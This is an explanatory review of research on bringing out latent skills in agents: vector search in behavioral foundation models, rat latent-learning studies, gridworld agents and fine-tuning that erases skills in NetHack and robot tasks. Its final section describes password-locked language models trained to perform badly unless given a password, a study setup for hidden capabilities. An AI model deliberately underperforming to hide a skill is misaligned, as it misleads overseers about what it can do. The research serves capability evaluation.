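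### How strong is the evidence?

A long enough search over an adjustable input could find useful behavior that the network produces only by accident. Running the same search on an untrained network would test this, but none of the variants that Sikchi and colleagues list does so. Still, an accident is very unlikely because the search was so short. Twenty humanoid episodes contain 6,000 steps, and the policy outputs 69 numbers at every step. The XLand agent, by comparison, had 100 million steps of fine-tuning on each level.

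It is less clear whether the gains count as new skills. A 10% gain on a walking task may just mean a slightly better walk, and an average percentage gain over many tasks doesn't show whether the agent improved slightly on many of them or went from failure to success on a few.

Sikchi and colleagues also investigated why the regression's vector fell short. On the three models trained on recorded data, they ran a much longer search of three million training steps, starting from a random vector. One version of the search tried to increase the true reward, and the other tried to increase the regression's version of it, for which $\pi_{z_r}$ should already have been the best policy. The second version still improved two of the models by roughly 10% to 15%. The policies had therefore not fully learned to maximize their own made-up rewards, and a different vector sometimes worked better. Searching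 with the true reward gave consistently better results, so the part of the reward that the regression dropped also mattered.

### A real robot with four extra kilograms

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried a similar search on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained a behavioral foundation model in simulation with 40 motion-capture recordings, then ran it on the robot. The model's vector has 256 numbers, and its policy network has about 32 million weights. A tester can specify a task with a reward, a motion to follow or a target pose.

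The researchers attached a 4 kg mass to the robot's torso and gave it the vector for standing on one leg. It lost its balance and collided with its surroundings within five seconds. They searched for a better vector in simulation, with a reward for keeping the right foot more than 15 cm off the ground and avoiding contact. The search used the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of vectors, keeps the best ones and draws the next batch from around them. With the new vector, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds without any change to the network's weights.

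The extra 4 kg on the torso was well outside the range the policy had trained on. Training varied the mass of each body part by at most 5%, so the torso would have had to weigh at least 80 kg for that load to be within range. The network could still balance with the load, but it couldn't find the right vector itself, so the search in simulation supplied it. The new vector may describe a pose that leans slightly against the load, in which case the search worked out how to compensate and the policy only had to hold the pose. The comparison also covers only one pose and one load.

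In a second test, Li and colleagues searched for a sequence of vectors to improve a leap on a surface with different friction, and reduced the tracking error by about 29%. This is weaker evidence of a latent skill because a search that can change the vector throughout a movement determines some of the behavior that the policy would otherwise determine, much like the robot-arm steering that Gökmen and colleagues studied.

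BFM-Zero's scores on reward tasks also depended on which recorded states went into the regression. The model was better at walking forwards, backwards and sideways with states from the motion-capture recordings, and better at rotating and crouching with states from its own training. A tester who had only one of these sets would have underrated the same network on one group of tasks. When the researchers repeated the procedure with different random samples of states, a few of the resulting vectors also did very badly at standing still.

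### Better vectors without practice

If regression chooses poor vectors, a better formula might bring out the same skills without any extra attempts at the task. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, argue that regression concentrates on the wrong states. Most recorded states have low rewards, so the vector that fits them all best may get the few valuable states wrong, and even rank them below worthless ones. Their theorem limits how much this can cost:

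$\text{loss in return} \le \lVert \Delta M \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty$

Here $\Delta r$ is the error in the made-up reward, and $\lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty$ is its largest size in any state. $\Delta M$ is the difference between the states the chosen policy visits and those the best policy visits. The loss is zero if either $\Delta r$ or $\Delta M$ is zero, so a vector can produce the wrong rewards and still select the best behavior. Regression minimizes only the reward error.

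Their method, BLS, starts from the regression's vector and splits the recorded states into high-reward and low-reward groups. It then adjusts $z$ to raise the made-up rewards of the first group and lower those of the second, with a penalty for moving too far from the regression's vector. This takes under two seconds, and the agent doesn't have to act.

In the example with three places, the result depends on the cutoff for high reward. If only B counts as high-reward, BLS keeps $z$ positive because B's feature is positive, and the agent still goes to A. If B and C both count and the penalty is weak enough, $z$ becomes negative and the agent goes to C.

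Tu and colleagues tested BLS on the 45 humanoid tasks with five copies of FB-CPR that differed only in their training seed. A score of 1 matches an expert.

| How the vector was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.496 |
| Weighted regression | 0.613 |
| BLS, starting from ordinary regression | 0.648 |
| BLS, starting from weighted regression | 0.700 |

Weighted regression multiplies each state's contribution by $e^{10r}$, so a state with a reward of 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a reward close to 0. This change alone improved the score by 24%. BLS then raised the score another 14%, for a total gain of 41% over ordinary regression. Sikchi and colleagues got about as large a gain from practice on the humanoid, though the two percentages are comparable only if both are measured from the same formula. An elicitation gap measured from ordinary regression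 will look much larger than one measured from weighted regression, even if the final behavior is the same.

The largest gap appeared in a maze task with a four-legged robot. Tu and colleagues trained HILP models with different numbers of features. With 50 features, ordinary regression gave a success rate of 74.3% and BLS gave 87.7%. With 500 features, ordinary regression gave 9.2%, while BLS gave 79.6% with the same networks. Anyone who used only ordinary regression, the usual procedure, would have concluded that the larger model could barely navigate the maze.

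Changing the form of the goal can help just as much. On 50 tasks that required the humanoid to reach a target pose, ordinary regression from a reward succeeded 14.4% of the time. Using the model's own encoding of the target pose as $z$ instead raised the success rate to 50%. BLS increased it only slightly, to 51.6%.

### An estimate of where the agent will go

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, approach the same problem by predicting which states each policy would visit. Their method, ZOL, estimates a weight $w_z(s)$ for every recorded state, which is how often $\pi_z$ would visit it compared with how often it appears in the data. It then searches for the vector with the highest value of

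$J(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,w_z(s)\,(r(s) - \bar r)\,]$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the data. Two penalties keep the weights from becoming extreme and the vector from moving too far. In the example with three places, accurate weights would give a $J$ of −0.83 for any positive $z$ and −0.33 for any negative one, so ZOL would correctly prefer C. The rewards at B wouldn't mislead it, because no policy stays there.

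On 16 standard control tasks, the average score was 592.5 with regression, 616.9 with LoLA and 627.2 with ZOL. ZOL's score may be too high, because the method has several adjustable settings and the ones Asadulaev and colleagues list as best differ from task to task. When they tried 72 combinations on all 16 tasks, the averages were around 595, barely above regression. If they chose the settings by their score on each task, the gain relied on running the agent many times, even though the formula itself requires no practice runs.

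Their humanoid results include a clear example of a latent skill, in a task where the humanoid has to raise one arm high and keep the other low. It scored 43 with weighted regression and 241 with ZOL in a 300-step episode. Even with weighted regression, it scored 189 on the mirror image of the task, so the low score on one side was a poor guide to what the network could do.

But ZOL lowered the scores on other tasks. A different arm position fell from 258 to 160, and one of the two splits tasks fell from 132 to 53. Of the 45 tasks, 31 improved and 14 got worse. The average rose by only about 3%, and the task with the high and low arms accounts for most of that gain. If a tester had kept whichever vector did better on each task, the average would have risen by about 8%.

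### How much of the gap remains

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer method that avoids calculating rewards for tens of thousands of recorded states but doesn't try to close the gap. The agent starts with no information about the task and updates its estimate of $z$ from the rewards it receives while acting. When several vectors fit those rewards, it favors the one with the highest predicted return. Within five episodes, it did as well as an agent using the vector that regression finds from 50,000 labeled states. Since the method fits the same kind of weighted sum to the rewards, it is likely to have many of the same limitations.

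When Rupf and colleagues also ran LoLA without resets and from an uninformed starting vector, it improved more slowly. They changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much LoLA depends on resets. Sikchi and colleagues had already found that starting from an arbitrary vector slows the search considerably.

Searching through practice also seems to need frequent rewards. Tu and colleagues gave LoLA and ReLA 20 episodes each on nine sets of navigation and manipulation tasks where rewards are rare. Averaged over five kinds of model, success rates were 28.7% for ordinary regression, 27.7% for LoLA, 20.8% for ReLA and 35.1% for BLS. LoLA probably did no better than regression because most of the vectors it tried earned no reward, which left it with little to compare. BLS used no practice, yet it found latent skill that someone using only LoLA might have concluded the models lacked.

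On the humanoid, the best vectors in Tu and colleagues' comparison scored 0.700, about 40% of the way from ordinary regression to an expert. The remaining 60% could be due to skills the network lacks or to vectors nobody has found. A tester could settle this for a network with one feature by trying both signs of $z$, but an exhaustive search is impossible with 256 features.

Some failures look more like B than C. In one maze that the robot had to explore through camera images, none of the five kinds of model succeeded more than 0.1% of the time with either regression or BLS. Two methods that start from the same vector can easily miss the same skill, so a tester could then run a long search that uses the true reward and starts from many different vectors. If that also found nothing, the next step would be to fine-tune the network.

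## Rats and gridworld agents: when a new goal does not bring out a skill

In the late 1920s, psychologists began to test whether a rat could learn its way through a maze without showing it. The usual sign of learning was a fall in errors, meaning turns into blind alleys. Blodgett (1929) used "latent learning" for any learning that does not show in performance.

Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with six choice points, once a day. The first group found food at the end from day 1, the second from day 3 and the third from day 7. The second and third groups improved very little until they found food, but soon afterwards they made about as few errors as the first group.

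Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran a longer version in a larger maze, also with one trial a day.

| Group | Days with food in the maze | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always fed | 1 to 17 | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | None | Fell a little |
| Fed late | 11 to 17 | Fell a little, then sharply on day 12 |

Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows the late group doing as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. In another Macmillan textbook figure, *Latent Learning*, the late group even seems to make fewer errors over the last week than the rats fed every day.

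The never-fed comparison group shows that an eleventh day of wandering does not by itself cause a sudden improvement. The always-fed group shows what good performance looks like. Its second day also serves as a rough from-scratch control, because by then those rats had eaten in the maze once and had hardly explored it. Their errors took many days to fall, so one meal does not normally teach a rat the route. The late group must therefore have gained something useful in its first ten days.

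### What the rats had learned

The late group may have done better for reasons other than knowing the maze. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, objected that rats eating in the maze for the first time on day 11 also differ from beginners in how hungry they are and how used they are to handling. Jensen preferred a design in which one group explores the test maze while another spends the same time in a smaller maze, and both then look for food in the test maze.

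Jensen ran three experiments of this kind, with 77 rats in six groups. In the first, the rats explored for three hours on each of two days and then had 16 trials with food. The explorers did better than the controls. In the second, Jensen closed the blind alleys during exploration and opened them for the test, and the explorers had no advantage. They also had no advantage in the third, where the maze had no blind alleys and many routes led to the food.

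These results suggest that the rats in the first experiment had mainly learned to avoid dead ends. Tolman had credited rats with a much broader ability, building a "cognitive map" of the maze and consulting it once they have a reason to. But with only about 13 rats per group, Jensen could easily have missed a modest advantage in the second and third experiments.

A rat could also improve suddenly without a map of the maze if it had a slight habit of taking the correct turn. Jensen describes a theory by Meehl and MacCorquodale in which an animal's tendency to make a turn is its habit strength multiplied by its drive, such as hunger. Suppose wandering leaves a rat with a habit strength of 6 for the correct turn and 5 for the blind alley. With a drive of 1, the tendencies differ by 1. If finding food raises the drive to 4 on the next run, they differ by 4, although the rat has learned nothing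 more about the turns.

Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticized two persistent errors, the claim that these experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement and the claim that only a cognitive map can explain them. Neither claim matters much for whether the rats had a latent skill. Whether they used a map or a habit, they could do better on day 10 than their errors indicated. But the explanation affects what else they could do, since a rat that has only learned to avoid dead ends will not know where to find something it has passed.

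### The same two phases in language models

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the rats' two phases with language models. In the first phase, each model wrote several answers to each question, and the training algorithm treated them all as equally good. This made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers it was already giving. In the second phase, ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers.

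The first phase alone raised each of six models' average score on six mathematics tests by 2.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The largest gain on any one test was by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went from 23.0% to 64.4% on a set of school-level word problems. The training contained no information about which answers were right, so it could hardly have taught the model arithmetic. This is good evidence of a latent skill, although part of that skill may have been giving answers in the form the test expected.

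The evidence that unrewarded practice helps later learning is weaker. After both phases, the models scored an average of 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models that had received rewards throughout. The largest gain came mostly from two small competition tests, where it amounts to about five more correct answers. Unlike the rats, the models also improved noticeably before they received any reward, so their skill was already starting to show.

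### Objects the agent only passed

In other experiments, researchers studied what rats learn about things they do not currently want. For example, thirsty rats ran through a maze that also contained food and were later tested when hungry. Philip Jensen called the results of such studies "highly contradictory". In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) gave artificial agents a similar test and got a clearer result.

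The agents moved through gridworlds that were mazes of square rooms. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agent had to walk to whichever one its goal named. In training, 15 of the objects in each maze served as goals. The other five never did, although the agent passed them many times. These five were different in every maze, so an agent that never had to find the red sphere in one maze could practice finding it in others. If it later failed to reach the red sphere in the first maze, the failure couldn't be explained by the goal being unfamiliar.

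The agent saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Each room was three squares by three, so from the middle of a room it saw only that room and its walls. To go directly to an object outside that view, it needed other information about where the object was.

Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of agent:

- One learned by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms each. Some mazes came up far more often than others, and under the rule the researchers used, the most common one would account for about 12% of training. The agent pursued five goals in a row in the same maze, which gave it a reason to remember what it had seen on the way.
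- The other learned by imitating optimal routes in 100 mazes of 25 rooms each, which all came up equally often.

Both did much worse on objects they had only passed than on the trained goals, even though the tests with trained goals used new starting points. The scores come from the most common mazes, so too little exposure probably doesn't explain the gap.

The agents did sometimes reach the passed-by objects, because an agent that wanders for long enough may come across one by chance. Their scores therefore overstate what they had learned about those objects. Testing the agents in completely new mazes would show by how much. For example, if an agent reached 30% of objects in a new maze and 35% of the passed-by objects in a familiar one, its earlier visits would have added about five percentage points to its score.

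### Why passing an object is not enough

When an agent walks past the red sphere on its way to the blue pyramid, training adjusts its weights to make the right moves more likely when the goal is the pyramid. That episode does not reward or correct the moves it would make if the goal were the sphere. Lampinen and colleagues also trained the networks to reproduce their observations, so the networks could not ignore the sphere, but reproducing an image of a sphere is a different task from finding the way back to it.

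An agent's exposure to information is therefore poor evidence that it has a latent skill. The low score here was probably accurate. The agent understood the goal and could walk to objects, but it did not know the way to the sphere, despite having passed it hundreds of times. A tester who knew about those passes might reasonably suspect that the test was flawed.

The agents' test was stricter than the rats' in one respect, because the agents had no rewarded visit to a passed-by object beforehand. Tolman and Honzik's late group ate in the maze on day 11, before it performed well on day 12. Brief fine-tuning would make the comparison fairer. Researchers could train the agent briefly to reach a passed-by object and, separately, an object they had just added to the same maze at a similar distance. If the agent learned the way to the passed-by object faster, its weights must have already contained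 something useful about that location that the new goal did not bring out.

Lampinen and colleagues found a different kind of failure in a text experiment. They trained a language model on 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with other symbols. In the training data for some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. According to the paper's recipe, 65 of the 129 training documents for each codebook contained the definition. The model could recite these pairs when given the codebook's name. It could also encode messages with them when the definition was in its context, but it almost always failed to do so without the definition.

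Here the model's weights did contain the missing information, so the failure looks much more like a case of a latent skill. A tester could have the model write out the definition and then use that copy to encode the message. Some of its training documents followed that order, and it did well on each step separately. The maze agents had no equally simple way to write out a map before setting off.

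### Giving the agent its past episodes

Lampinen and colleagues then trained new agents that received recordings of past episodes along with the current one. They call this oracle retrieval because the agent did not have to find the relevant recordings itself. In the reinforcement learning version, the recordings were stored states of the agent's memory, with irrelevant episodes mixed in. In the imitation version, every recording came from the right maze, included the goal object and started at or near the agent's current position.

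The recordings significantly improved success on passed-by objects in both versions, but success on these objects stayed far below success on the trained goals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that turning a memory into a long series of moves is harder than looking up a single fact. The stored memory states may also have been out of date, because the network kept changing after it recorded them.

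Recordings helped only agents that had learned to use them. A reinforcement learning agent trained with recordings but only one goal per episode did well on trained goals and failed on objects it had only passed by. Another agent, trained on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, also did poorly on such objects. In the codebook experiment, retrieval scored only about 6% without training examples that showed how to use a definition.

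The recordings contain only what the agent has already experienced, but the agents with recordings were different networks from the agents without them and had used recordings throughout training. Their success therefore shows little about what the original agents could do, which makes it hard to call this elicitation.

Even an agent trained with recordings gets much of what it was missing from retrieval. Its weights let it interpret a recording and walk to an object, but the recording supplies the object's location. In the imitation version, the recording is close to a set of directions, because the agent can follow the recorded route until it sees the object and then walk over to it. Testing the agent in a maze it had never visited, with recordings made there by another agent, would help separate the two contributions. If those recordings worked just as well, the agent's own experience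 of a maze would add nothing.

Whether a test should provide recordings depends on how people will use the agent. If the agent will keep a log of its experience and search it, the log is part of the system, and testing the system without it would underrate it. The agent should also search the log itself during the test, because choosing the right episode can be the hardest part. If the agent will have no log, a score with hand-picked recordings overstates what it can do.

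This also complicates the comparison with rats. A rat can remember its earlier visits during the test, while the plain agent has only what training left in its weights. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that rats may rely on something like retrieval, since damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering past events, has impaired latent learning in some experiments, though not in others.

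### Why a new goal worked in XLand

The XLand agent coped when its goal changed partway through an episode, even without its memory of the room, so it must have been able to find the objects it needed by looking around. AdA could also gather what it needed during the test, over several attempts at the same task.

The gridworld agents also had general skills that worked with many goals. But a new goal specifies an object without its location, and searching 25 or 49 rooms for it takes a long time. The two results are compatible if changing the goal can redirect a skill but can't provide a fact that the agent hasn't stored in a usable form and doesn't have time to discover.

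A tester could check this explanation by changing the goal partway through a run. Suppose the red sphere is on the way to the blue pyramid, which is a trained goal. The tester could send the agent to the pyramid and switch the goal to the sphere as soon as the sphere came into view. If the agent then walked to the sphere, not knowing the way would explain its failure from the usual starting point. If it walked past the sphere again, the problem would be how it responds to goals, and the original score might have hidden a skill.

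## NetHack: fine-tuning that erases the skill being sought

When a new goal does not bring out a skill, fine-tuning the agent might, but it can also destroy the skill, as it did with the humanoid policies that lost their abilities within a few steps of retraining. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens and measures it in two video games and a simulated robot task.

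### Damage to skills the agent is not using

A task's close situations are those the agent meets soon after starting, and its far situations are those it can reach only by getting through the close ones. Early in fine-tuning, nearly all the agent's experience comes from close situations, so training adjusts the weights to improve its behavior there. The same weights control its behavior in far situations. If that behavior gets worse, training does not correct it, because the agent earns or loses no reward in situations it doesn't reach.

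In one example, a simulated robot arm can pick up an object and put it somewhere else, but it can't open a drawer. Its new task is to open a drawer and then move an object. At first the arm can't open the drawer, so it never reaches the second step, and its skill at moving objects collapses before it learns the first. Once it can open the drawer, it struggles to relearn how to move objects. A tester who stopped the run at that point might conclude that the arm had never been able to pick anything up.

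A toy problem with two adjustable weights, $w$ and $b$, shows where the damage comes from. An agent has to walk right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its only input, $o$, is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. It steps right with probability

$\sigma(wo + b)$

where $\sigma$, as before, rises from 0 to 1. Wołczyk and colleagues trained the agent on the return journey alone, then on the whole trip.

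Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the first round of training leaves $w$ at 0 and $b$ at −3. The agent then steps right about 5% of the time both on the way out and on the way home, which works for going home but not for fetching the apple. Further training has to make it step right on the way out, and because the input is so small, this happens almost entirely by raising $b$. Once $b$ is close to 3, the agent steps right about 95% of the time on the way out, and almost as often on the way home.

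A larger $c$ makes training rely more on $w$, which affects the two journeys in opposite ways. In the experiments, the agent forgot more when $c$ was small. It also forgot more when the apple was further away, because it took longer to get back to the part of the task it knew.

### Two ways to lose a skill

The arm with the drawer is an example of a state coverage gap, where the agent performs well in states far from the start of the task but poorly in states close to it.

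In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert. It behaves fairly well everywhere, but its errors add up, so it seldom gets far. For example, an agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps survives 200 steps only about 13% of the time. Fine-tuning then improves its early play but damages its play in the later stages it rarely reaches.

### Preserving the old behavior

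To prevent this, researchers can add a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy $\pi_*$. Training then minimizes

$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $B$ is a collection of situations. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the old policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, the penalty is 0 for a new policy that does the same, 0.37 for one that goes each way half the time, and 1.76 for one that goes right 90% of the time.

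The choice of $B$ matters a great deal. In kickstarting, $B$ contains the situations the agent is getting into now. In replay, it contains situations saved from before fine-tuning, including ones the agent can't currently reach. (Wołczyk and colleagues call this behavioral cloning, a name that also covers ordinary imitation.)

They also tried two methods without this penalty. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights themselves, especially the weights that mattered most to the old policy. Episodic memory keeps some old experience in the pool the training algorithm learns from, so it works only with algorithms that reuse stored experience.

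### NetHack: from 5,000 points to 650

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run, so an agent has to learn general tactics. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network that other researchers had trained to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, on 115 billion recorded steps. The network scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first dungeon level, while the bot went much deeper. This difference is an example of an imperfect cloning gap. Wołczyk's team fine-tuned the network to increase its score and tested each resulting agent in 1,000 games.

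| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with replay | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning wiped out 88% of the score and left the agent slightly worse than one trained from scratch. The usual from-scratch control would have been badly misleading here because, on its own, it suggests that the earlier training contributed nothing, while the zero-shot score shows that it helped.

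The original network could already score 5,218 of the 10,588 points, but the rest may come from new tactics it learned during fine-tuning. The comparison with plain fine-tuning is also imperfect, because the researchers turned off a small training bonus for random actions whenever they used a method to preserve old behavior. Plain fine-tuning apparently kept this bonus, which could have caused some of the loss of skill.

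To measure each later skill more directly, the researchers let AutoAscend play until it first entered either level 4 or Sokoban, a side branch where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders. They saved 200 games at each point and had each agent continue from there. Plain fine-tuning erased the Sokoban skill, which earns no immediate points. Kickstarting had the highest overall score but also had trouble preserving this skill, because the agent did not reach Sokoban early in fine-tuning and the penalty did not apply there. Replay, which kept training the agent on the puzzles, preserved the skill better.

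VPT, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos, had shown a similar weakness. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that VPT's fine-tuning made some progress and then collapsed when its developers removed the penalty for moving away from its old policy.

### Montezuma's Revenge: a room the agent used to know

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps, and rewards are very rare. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent only on Room 7 and later rooms. They then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1, which created a state coverage gap.

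During fine-tuning, the researchers regularly put the agent straight into Room 7 to see what it could still do. With plain fine-tuning, its success rate there dropped considerably. The rate started to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent began reaching the room by itself, but never returned to its original level. With replay or EWC, the rate stayed close to its original level throughout. Replay also gave a better final score than plain fine-tuning or training from scratch.

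Fine-tuning damaged only some skills. Even the agent with plain fine-tuning quickly left the first room, where it had never trained, so it kept some general ability to explore. Later in training, however, it visited fewer rooms than the agent with replay.

### A robot task where every ordinary test is misleading

In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to complete four stages in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The researchers pretrained it on the last two stages until it succeeded every time.

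After plain fine-tuning on the full sequence, the arm did about as well as one trained from scratch. Within the first 100,000 steps, its success at pushing around the wall fell to zero, even though the network still assigned a high probability to some of the right movements. The arm later relearned that stage, but with a different solution. When fine-tuning included replay, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

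This case would be much harder to recognize than NetHack. The original arm can't do the first stage, so it would score zero on the whole sequence in a zero-shot test. After fine-tuning, it would score the same as the from-scratch control. Both results suggest that the arm has no relevant skill, even though it could perform half the task perfectly.

The amount of unfamiliar work at the start also matters. To measure its effect, Wołczyk and colleagues used

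$\text{forward transfer} = \dfrac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$

where $A$ is the arm's average success rate on a stage over the whole training run, and $A_0$ is the same figure for an arm trained from scratch. A value of 1 means the arm succeeded throughout, and 0 means that pretraining gave it no advantage. The table shows the results for pushing around the wall.

| Unfamiliar stages at the start | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Replay |
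|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The figures for plain fine-tuning are very uncertain, so the decline down that column may be partly chance. But a single unfamiliar stage removed most of the benefit of pretraining. When the researchers put the two familiar stages first, the arm forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the other methods or slightly better. The skills and the network were the same, so this is good evidence that the order caused the problem.

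### Why the best remedy differs

Kickstarting worked best in NetHack but failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task. In NetHack, the old policy played reasonably from the first step, so staying close to it did little harm. In the other two, the old policy had never trained on the early part of the task, and kickstarting kept pulling the agent back towards the old policy's useless behavior there. Replay protected only the later skills and left the agent free to change its early behavior.

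*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general rule for agents pretrained on recorded data. If the pretrained policy performs better than the recordings, fine-tuning should stay close to the policy. If the recordings are better, fine-tuning should keep using them. The rule correctly predicted which approach would do better, or that the two would do about equally well, in 45 of 63 settings. When the policy and the recordings were about equally good, it was right in only 2 of 8.

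Outside testers often have no access to the original training data, and *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) addresses fine-tuning without it. If a simulator can start from late situations, testers could make their own replay data by running the original agent from those situations and recording its choices. This would also be a fairly safe way to elicit skills, because the penalty only teaches the agent to do what it already did.

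When the old behavior is poor, a strong penalty for departing from it can stop the agent from improving. A disappointing result with replay or kickstarting therefore doesn't prove that a skill is absent either.

### Larger models forget less, under some conditions

Work since 2024 is more encouraging for large models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. When both methods performed equally well on a new task, reinforcement learning erased much less of what the model could do before. For example, they trained a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

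Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning of this kind trains on the model's own outputs and makes the successful ones more likely, so the policy moves away from its starting point gradually. Across training methods, forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the new task. Testers can measure this divergence during fine-tuning without a list of old skills to check. But they did not study algorithms that reuse stored experience, like the one in the robot sequence.

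The NetHack agent also learned from its own attempts, but it still lost the skill. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *Simple Recipe Works*. They trained large robot models on one task after another and found almost no forgetting. They used reinforcement learning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. They then removed one part of the setup at a time.

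| Setup | Success lost on earlier tasks (points) | Success on tasks never trained in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning and LoRA | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Small network instead | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| No LoRA | 40.9 | 0.0% |

The small network lost only 11.4 points, probably because it had learned so little in the series. Its success rate on the untrained tasks had been 56.2% at the start. It had 12 million weights, which is closer to the NetHack network's 33 million than to the large robot model's 7 billion.

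Hu and colleagues used separate tasks, so the robot never had to master one to reach another. Their results suggest that the drawer problem is less likely with large models and LoRA, but they don't rule it out.

A skill can also remain latent in the weights after a model stops showing it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes robot models that learned a series of tasks by imitation. In one series, one model's success on earlier tasks fell by about 75 percentage points without replaying data from those tasks, but barely fell with replay. When performance on old tasks did decline, a few steps of fine-tuning on them could restore it.

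Another option is to leave the weights unchanged. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents write notes and software tools for themselves between rounds of NetHack. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000 over 40 rounds of updates, though the setup differs, so these scores are hard to compare with those from 2024. Such an agent can't lose skills from its weights, but the notes and tools it writes can still make it play worse. In the board game Go, Claude Opus 5's results dropped sharply in the final round because of a mistake in making a tool. Deleting the saved notes and tools would at least restore the original agent.

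### Testing the fine-tuning method

A failed fine-tuning run can mean that the agent lacks the skill or that the run destroyed it. Slow progress, as on the Kinetix level with large obstacles, is similarly ambiguous. Testers can separate the two explanations by trying the same method on a skill they know the agent has:

1. Choose a skill that the original agent shows reliably.
2. Build a task in which the agent has to get through something unfamiliar before it can use that skill.
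3. Fine-tune the agent on this task with the same settings and budget as in the main test.
4. During the run, regularly start the agent at the point where it needs the known skill, and record how well it does.

If the known skill disappears, failure in the main test is very weak evidence that the other skill was absent. The failure is stronger evidence if the known skill survives, although a rarely used skill might be more fragile than a well-practiced one.

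Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, ran a similar check on language models they were training to fix software bugs. Their system removed a task from training once a model had solved it in all eight attempts of a group. At step 350 of training, they gave each model four attempts at each of 900 tasks removed from its training, to see whether it could still do them. They repeated the test at step 500.

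The model with 9 billion weights scored almost the same both times, but the one with 4 billion fell from 0.952 to 0.851 on one group of 300 tasks. The training reward could not show this drop because it covered only the tasks still in training. An adjusted version could not show it either, because it counted every removed task as solved.

Badly formatted or cut-off output caused some of the loss. In that group, it ended 28 of 1,200 attempts early, up from 3. Each of these attempts scored −1, when the highest possible score was 1, so the 25 extra cases can explain at most about four of the ten points. The rest of the decline must have come from attempts that ended normally or ran out of time, where the model failed to fix bugs it had previously fixed.

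## Language models with planted skills: telling revealed from taught

A fine-tuning method is easiest to judge on a skill that testers know the agent has. Game agents seldom offer such a case, because nobody can be certain which skills were in their weights before fine-tuning. Language model researchers have created such cases by training a skill into a model, hiding it, and then trying to recover it with methods an outsider could use.

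### Hiding a skill behind a password

A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a certain password and badly if it doesn't. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the idea. For most tasks they built the models as follows:

1. They trained a capable model, such as a version of Deepseek with 7 billion weights, to do the task as well as possible.
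2. They trained a much smaller model, usually Pythia-1B, to imitate the capable one. It made real attempts at the task, but they were usually poor.
3. They took a fresh copy of the capable model and trained it on both sets of answers. Prompts with the password came with the good answers, and prompts without it came with the poor ones.

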